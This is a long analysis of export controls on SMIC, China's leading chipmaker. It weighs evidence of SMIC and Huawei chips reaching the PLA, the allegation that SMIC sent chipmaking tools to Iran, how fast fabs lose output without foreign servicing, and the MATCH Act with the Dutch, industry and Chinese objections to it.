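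Another company, Landship Information Technology, fits AI systems to military vehicles, including those of the state arms maker Norinco. Landship claimed in a white paper promoting its services that its technology, built on Huawei chips, could quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft.

The larger studies contain little about Huawei because they focus on other questions. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) left most requests for chips to later work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an earlier report on contract awards from CSET, their research centre at Georgetown University, concentrated on who won the contracts. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick looked for American hardware and found, for example, a PLA laboratory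 that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s in May 2025. They also noticed that many tenders required domestic technology, but could not estimate how much American hardware the PLA uses.

A requirement for domestic equipment does not prove that the chip inside was Chinese. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate data company WireScreen, reports that military units often tried to put Nvidia processors in servers from approved Chinese brands so that the order looked like a domestic purchase. The study focused on American chips, so its counts can't be used to calculate the share that Huawei supplied.

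The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* reported that an Nvidia spokesman argued the PLA's requests were for far too few chips for advanced AI. The article took this to suggest that the PLA relied partly on domestic makers such as Huawei. But the PLA may have requested few chips because its projects were small. Probasco and colleagues found that most requests had modest budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes.

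A confirmed Huawei Ascend chip in a PLA server would not prove that SMIC made its dies, because the dies in an Ascend bought in 2024 or 2025 could have come from TSMC. A Kunpeng processor would be even weaker evidence, since TSMC made earlier generations and may have made the latest. From 2026, an Ascend is stronger evidence of SMIC's involvement, because SMIC makes the logic dies of the Ascend 950. Huawei sells so many Ascends in China, and so many contractors promote them, that it would be surprising if none with SMIC dies had reached the armed forces.

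### Why outsiders cannot follow a chip inside China

An imported chip passes through customs and may have a licence, a declared buyer and a shipping record. A die that SMIC makes in Shanghai can go to a Chinese packager, a Huawei warehouse, a server maker, a contractor and finally an army unit without creating any such record outside China. Analysts also cannot buy a server from a military command centre and cut it open, as they can with a Huawei phone.

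The contractors are also hard to track. WireScreen mapped 374 companies that supplied or bid to supply advanced processors to Chinese military and government buyers. They ranged from listed companies to one-person shells, and some had switched in a day from trading food to distributing processors. If a small company is put on a US list, it can close and its staff can start again under another name.

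Military use is even harder to trace when the PLA rents chips instead of buying them. Its logistics force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for time on processors in a commercial data centre. If the data centre used Huawei chips for this work, the sales records for those chips would show only a civilian buyer.

Researchers are losing access to records they have used. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, and classified purchases were never public. Sun reports that Beijing has restricted foreign access to company registers, court records and academic databases. The lack of a documented SMIC chip in a PLA system is therefore weak evidence that there are none, and it is not evidence that there are many.

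### The Iran allegation

On 26 March 2026, a month into the United States and Israel's war with Iran, two senior Trump administration officials told Reuters that SMIC had sent chipmaking tools to Iran's military. The shipments had begun about a year earlier, according to *China’s top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 2026).

The officials said the equipment went to Iran's "military industrial complex" and could help make any electronics that need chips, NDTV reported. They also said the cooperation "almost certainly" included technical training, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC sent chipmaking tools to Iran's military, Trump administration officials say*. That wording suggests they inferred the training.

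They spoke anonymously about non-public government information and did not release shipping records or identify the types of machines or the recipients. It was unclear whether the tools had played any part in the war. SMIC did not respond to requests for comment but has repeatedly denied military ties, and Beijing says its trade with Iran is normal and commercial, according to The Express Tribune's *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military*.

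The allegation is serious but so far unproven. SMIC buys chipmaking machines rather than making them, so it would presumably have sent equipment it already had or had bought for the purpose. If any of that equipment was American, sending it to Iran without a licence would almost certainly have broken US law. The Defense Post's *US Claims China Sent Chip Tech to Iran’s Military* notes that the officials did not say whether it was. Proof of the shipments would show that SMIC had dealt with a foreign military, but not that Chinese forces use its advanced chips.

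### How much advanced computing armed forces need

Most weapons do not need 7 nm chips. A missile or aircraft takes years to develop and stays in service for decades, so its processors are often several generations old. DigiChina notes that military vehicles use 28 and 40 nm chips, which SMIC can make in quantity. Modelling nuclear explosions and hypersonic missiles takes far more computing, but China built the world's first two exascale supercomputers (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2021, before SMIC's N+2 process appeared in a phone.

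Military spending on chips is also small. DigiChina reports that the PLA spends 2 per cent of its budget on chips and that this spending should peak at $853 million a year. Those figures don't agree, because 2 per cent of China's official defence budget for 2022, about $230 billion, would be $4.6 billion. Either amount is small compared with the more than $300 billion of chips China was importing each year.

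AI could change this. The requests that Probasco and colleagues read include some for systems to predict political unrest, find ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, which covers the speed of the assessments but not their quality.

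These uses need modern processors, but perhaps not many by the standards of a commercial AI company. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 servers, which NUDT bought for about $55 million. If each server held eight processors, a common arrangement, the cluster had about 3,800. At the yields assumed earlier for the Ascend 910C, SMIC could make the dies for that many chips from about 475 wafers, or 1 per cent of a month's production at a capacity of 45,000. A hundred such clusters would take a little over a month of SMIC's capacity, but a quarter of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so memory would be a tighter limit than wafers.

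This demand could be larger than published contracts suggest, because the biggest programmes are probably secret. Still, the calculation gives some support to Nvidia, which told The Wire China that China has "more than enough" domestic chips "for every military use". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, because it wants permission to sell more chips to China. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls chip shortages the greatest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI. Both claims could be right, because the PLA could have all the chips it needs for its own servers while the country has too few to build the best models.

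McFaul and Bresnick consider those models a military asset in themselves. Commercial laboratories train China's most capable AI systems, and the PLA then adapts them. More computing for the laboratories can therefore help the PLA even if none of the extra chips are diverted to it. This is the best argument that SMIC's total advanced capacity matters to the PLA. So far it applies more to Nvidia than to SMIC, because DeepSeek and others trained many of the models on American-designed chips. SMIC's role will grow if more laboratories follow Zhipu, which is reportedly training models on Huawei chips. The argument is also very broad, since almost any improvement in civilian AI would count as help to the military.

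Reuters found about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human control. A ground station can make up for inefficient processors by using more of them, but a drone has to carry its own battery, so it benefits more from chips made on a finer process, which do the same work on less power. Each drone may need only one small processor. At the defect rate assumed earlier, a SMIC wafer yields about 350 phone-sized dies, so a thousand wafers could equip about 350,000 drones.

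## Whether cutting off more equipment would slow SMIC

American companies need a licence to send machines or spare parts to SMIC's advanced fabs, and BIS normally refuses it. Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell SMIC some machines and maintain the ones it has. In December 2026 the US Congress was preparing to vote on the MATCH Act, which would block much of that trade. The act would probably hold back SMIC's expansion at 7 nm and below for several years. Its effect on production lines that are already running is much harder to estimate.

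### What a machine needs after delivery

Parts in chipmaking machines wear out quickly. The laser in a DUV lithography machine fires thousands of pulses a second, and the gas chamber that produces the light has to be replaced regularly. The plasma that cuts the wafer in an etcher also erodes the machine's parts, including the electrostatic chuck, a plate that grips the wafer with electric charge. The manufacturer usually supplies the replacement parts and the engineers who fit them. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) also lists software updates and training as part of the service.

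Each machine also drifts out of adjustment as it heats up and ages, and engineers have to recalibrate it. Drift matters more for SMIC's N+3 process than for a 28 nm process, because the gaps in N+3's finest wiring layer are only about 10 nm wide. Fabs also need a steady supply of chemicals. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coating used in immersion lithography, and it keeps for only months, so SMIC cannot store several years' supply.

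ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese companies are thought to be running more than 300 of the DUV machines they have bought. If all the service revenue came from those machines, each would cost $3 million to $5 million a year to maintain. The true figure is lower because ASML also services other equipment in China.

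Poor maintenance would probably reduce SMIC's yield before it stopped any machines, and the loss would be greatest for large dies. If the defect density rose from the 0.2 per square centimetre assumed earlier to 0.3, the Poisson formula implies that the yield of an Ascend 950 die would fall from 45 to 30 per cent, giving a third fewer working dies per wafer. A phone processor's yield would fall from 76 to 66 per cent, giving about an eighth fewer.

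### How fast output would fall

There is no good public measurement of how quickly a fab loses output when its suppliers leave. The closest test came in October 2022, when American toolmakers pulled their staff out of advanced Chinese fabs. Ten months later Huawei was selling phones with processors from SMIC's N+2 line, and SMIC later developed N+3. SMIC could evidently run American machines without much help from American engineers. But it still had Dutch and Japanese support, and it had bought many machines early, so the episode is a poor guide to the effects of a complete cut-off.

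SMIC has some spare lithography capacity. In December 2024, sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough immersion machines at two Shanghai fabs to process 85,000 wafers a month. If it now processes 45,000 advanced wafers a month, it could lose almost half of those machines before lithography limited its output. If 10 per cent of the working machines failed each year and none were repaired, that would take about six years, or just under three if 20 per cent failed each year. The real spare capacity is smaller, because one of the fabs concentrates on 14 nm chips and N+3 probably needs more exposures than N+2. But SMIC could strip broken machines for parts to make the others last longer.

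China could also move machines from other fabs. Based on the earlier estimate of exposure time, making 80,000 N+2 wafers a month would take about 41 lithography machines running nonstop. China has 300 or more, though not all of them can print 7 nm-class chips.

According to CSIS, SMIC was already short of etching, deposition and inspection machines. Each one that failed could therefore reduce output at once. Many of these machines are American, and their makers already need licences to service them in advanced fabs, so a new law would change little for the American machines. It would have more effect on Japanese equipment and on ASML's lithography machines.

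Even a large fall in SMIC's output might not reduce the supply of Ascend chips for a while. Huawei's planned Ascend production for 2026 needs at most about 8,200 wafers a month, and high-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit than wafers. If SMIC produced 20,000 advanced wafers a month, its output could fall by more than half before Huawei ran short of logic dies for its AI chips, provided that SMIC first cut production of phone processors and other designers' chips.

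### What the MATCH Act would require

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. The United States currently exempts Dutch and Japanese exporters from most of its rules on foreign-made machines. The act would give those governments a deadline to adopt equivalent controls of their own, and would extend US law to their companies if they did not. Both the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) follow the same sequence:

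1. The Commerce and State departments list the machines that China cannot adequately replace and the fabs that make advanced chips.
2. They ask each allied country that makes such machines to stop selling them anywhere in China, and to stop selling almost anything to the listed fabs.
3. If an ally has not done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department applies US controls to that country's exports, either directly or by restricting the American parts inside the machines.
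4. If the ally later adopts equivalent rules, the United States can lift its own. It must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its rules.

The third step gives Washington leverage over ASML because the company builds its DUV light sources in California. The act also removes the allowance for small amounts of American content, so a Japanese etching machine with a single American part could come under US law if it was going to a listed fab.

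CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that supports the act, says it covers machines including those for immersion lithography and cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The House text also requires officials to consider parts such as electrostatic chucks, lasers, optics and DUV light sources. China's own toolmakers need parts like these, so the act could slow them as well as SMIC.

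Officials would also have to judge whether China makes a comparable machine in large numbers. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese machine is comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. A Chinese lithography machine that worked well enough for SMIC would therefore not count if TSMC still preferred ASML's.

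| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House committee text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC as warranting comprehensive controls | Names none; officials identify the advanced fabs |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Exports to advanced Chinese fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
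| Servicing in those fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |

The Senate bill is stricter on servicing, because its countrywide controls also restrict servicing covered machines outside the advanced fabs. A 28 nm fab owned by a Chinese company could therefore lose ASML's support too. The controls also restrict moving covered machines within China. The bill exempts existing fabs, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, whose owners are headquartered outside China and the other countries of concern. The House text would expire after five years.

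Negotiators later combined parts of the two versions. Faisal reported on 4 December that allies would get 150 days, and that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned from servicing them. The effect would depend on how many servicing licences officials approved, and a later administration could change the policy without a new law.

Including CXMT in the Senate bill may affect Huawei's AI chip production more than including SMIC does, because CXMT needs more machines to expand its output of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component of those chips.

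### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. In June the House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, drafted a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

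On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed, which included the MATCH Act. Earlier that day, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) had reported Democratic senator Ruben Gallego's warning that the act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. As of 8 December, both chambers still had to vote on the agreed text. The House could do so that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

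Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced machines that companies can currently export to China.

### The case for the act

Supporters of the act want to close the gap between American and allied export controls, which lets SMIC replace a banned American etcher with a Japanese one. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes this uneven treatment of American toolmakers as one of the problems the act is meant to solve.

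Lithography is the supporters' strongest example, because ASML dominates the supply of immersion machines and the only other makers are in Japan. FDD Action, an advocacy group in Washington, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", as quoted by IO+. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. These purchases support the group's view that China still needs the machines, but they also mean the act would take effect after heavy stockpiling.

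John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee and a co-sponsor, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, ASML will eventually lose its Chinese sales whatever Washington does, and the machines it sells until then will help its future competitors.

### Dutch, industry and Chinese objections

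The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding what ASML may export. It told Politico in November that the act's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit. His trade minister planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also argued that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

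This objection applies whether or not the controls work. The Netherlands has imposed its own restrictions on ASML's sales since 2019, when it blocked the first EUV sale to China, and it could adopt further controls without accepting that Congress has the right to impose them. The MATCH Act would leave it little choice, because an ally could keep US law from applying to its companies only by adopting controls with the same practical effect as the US ones.

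ASML has more money at stake than any other company. It expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, down from 36 per cent in 2024. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales in China are at risk, including sales of new machines. The loss could be smaller because the act exempts existing foreign-owned fabs and ASML could still sell uncovered equipment to Chinese fabs that do not make advanced chips. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose business.

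ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that heavier pressure gives China more reason to develop its own machines. Other critics argue that a Chinese fab has reason to leave its lithography machines intact while it expects the manufacturer to repair them, but would have little to lose by taking them apart and copying them once that support ended. That risk is real for spare parts, which SMIC would need urgently. Copying a whole lithography machine is far harder, because it would also require reproducing the lenses and the methods used to align them.

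Beijing has objected to the act and the other China measures in the defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served no one's interest, as Chow reported. China could retaliate by further restricting exports of critical raw materials. It could also punish ASML for obeying US law, since foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions risk heavy penalties under decrees China adopted in 2026.

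### What China can make itself

Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in machines that clean wafers and strip off used light-sensitive coating. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was roughly 50 per cent self-sufficient in these. Across all chipmaking equipment, TrendForce reported an estimate of about 35 per cent for 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, with etching and deposition above 40 per cent.

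Those shares cover fabs of every kind and are probably lower on 7 nm lines. According to Reuters, Chinese officials have been telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies, but they relax the requirement for advanced lines because some of the machines are not available domestically.

**Etching and deposition.** Reuters reported that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, was testing etchers on one of SMIC's 7 nm lines in late 2025, after SMIC had used Naura's machines at 14 nm. Naura had also made electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in machines from the American company Lam Research, which could no longer service them. The replacement chucks are good evidence that a servicing ban would speed up the copying of parts. They also suggest that some fabs could keep foreign etchers running longer than the manufacturers expect.

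SMIC's shortage of American inspection machines suggests that Chinese ones were not yet good enough for its advanced lines. Inspection machines have to find nanometre-scale faults on a wafer at high speed and distinguish harmful faults from harmless ones.

**DUV lithography.** Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, has spent years developing an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, but there is no public evidence that a fab uses one in volume production. A government catalogue in September 2024 listed a Chinese DUV machine with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay error (the misalignment between successive patterns) of up to 8 nm. An 8 nm error would take up most of the gap between two lines in N+3's finest wiring layer.

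The Yuliangsheng prototype that SMIC was testing in 2025 is a separate immersion machine. An immersion machine good enough for 28 nm chips could in principle make 7 nm-class ones through multi-patterning, as ASML's have. But it would have to align each extra exposure accurately, thousands of times a day, without breaking down.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. China should need less time because it can study a proven design and hire people who have worked on it, but it still has to make optics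 and light sources reliable enough for a fab.

### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Export controls probably help Chinese toolmakers improve. A fab loses money when an unreliable machine spoils its wafers, so managers who can buy from Lam or Tokyo Electron have little reason to try a new Chinese etcher. When they can't, Chinese toolmakers get the orders and the chance to find faults under real production conditions. Naura's replacement chucks, for example, met a need that the controls created.

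It is harder to establish how much of China's progress the controls caused. In September 2026, Hale reported a finding that Chinese companies had benefited from the controls (*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*). A rise in Chinese equipment sales after 2022 would not prove that the controls helped. Beijing founded the Big Fund in 2014, years before the controls, and would have gone on subsidising toolmakers without them. China was also building many new fabs, which would have raised its toolmakers' sales even without the controls.

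A stronger test would be whether the Chinese share grew faster after 2022 in the types of machine that the United States and its allies restricted than in those they left alone, as it should have if controls speed up substitution. Chinese companies now do best in cleaning, where controls are relatively light, and worst in lithography, where controls are tightest. Comparing today's shares would give the wrong answer, though, because governments restricted lithography machines on the grounds that China could not make them. Researchers would need each type's share for several years before and after the controls, and would have to allow for how hard each machine is to build.

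Chinese spending on foreign machines jumped between 2022 and 2024, which also shows that domestic machines were far from fully replacing them. Some of the spending was stockpiling, but companies with good domestic alternatives would have had less need to stockpile.

Controls can slow SMIC now but help its future suppliers. SMIC lacks EUV machines, and its best process is about half as dense as TSMC's, a gap that Epoch AI expects to last about five years. During that time, SMIC has to use more processing steps and accept worse chips. Whether tighter controls are worthwhile for the United States depends on how much slowing SMIC for those years matters and how much sooner the pressure would give China a working lithography industry. If Congress passed the act in December 2026 with the House's five-year limit, it would expire in late 2031, after both of the reported dates for Chinese EUV chips.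 Even if the prototype made a working chip by then, SMIC would need many reliable machines to use EUV in volume.

The evidence for the slowdown is better than the evidence for the speed-up. CSIS's sources and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, both described machines that SMIC could not fully use because it lacked supporting equipment, although Zhao did not blame export controls. Controls on supporting equipment can evidently leave a fab's most expensive machines idle.

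Stopping Dutch and Japanese sales should slow SMIC's expansion more than another restriction on American companies would. In the first few years, controls on etching, deposition and inspection machines would probably slow it more than controls on immersion lithography machines, because China already has many of those.

### Why SMIC's profits don't settle the question

SMIC's profit for its shareholders nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, but this does not show that export controls have failed to limit its advanced chip production. Most of SMIC's business is in older chips, and the controls may let it charge more to customers who cannot use TSMC. The controls could therefore raise SMIC's profits even if it makes fewer advanced chips than it would have without them.

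State support also makes SMIC's technical progress less dependent on profit. Capstone, a Washington consultancy, argues in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that this support helps SMIC absorb the higher costs and lower yields of multi-patterning, which would be uneconomic for most chipmakers. Capstone adds that SMIC's chips can be useful without matching the best foreign ones. That is a fair objection to judging the controls only by which node SMIC reaches, since a large supply of slightly worse chips could still meet much of China's demand.

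The effect of the controls is the difference between SMIC's advanced output and what it would have been without them. No one can observe the second figure, but one rough substitute is TSMC's progress from a similar starting point. TSMC went from about 90 million transistors per square millimetre on its first 7 nm process to about 138 million on N5 in roughly two years, a gain of more than 50 per cent. SMIC took a little over two years to go from N+2 to N+3 and increased density by about 22 per cent. TSMC used EUV for N5, so the comparison reflects the loss of the main thing the controls denied SMIC, but it also reflects differences in money, experience and talent unrelated to the controls.

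The other is SMIC's own plan to expand from about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in late 2024 to 50,000 a month by late 2025. If it reached the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated, the controls barely delayed that expansion. If Nikkei's much lower figure was right, the expansion had stalled. A reliable count of finished wafers from SMIC's advanced lines would be better evidence than any of its profit figures.
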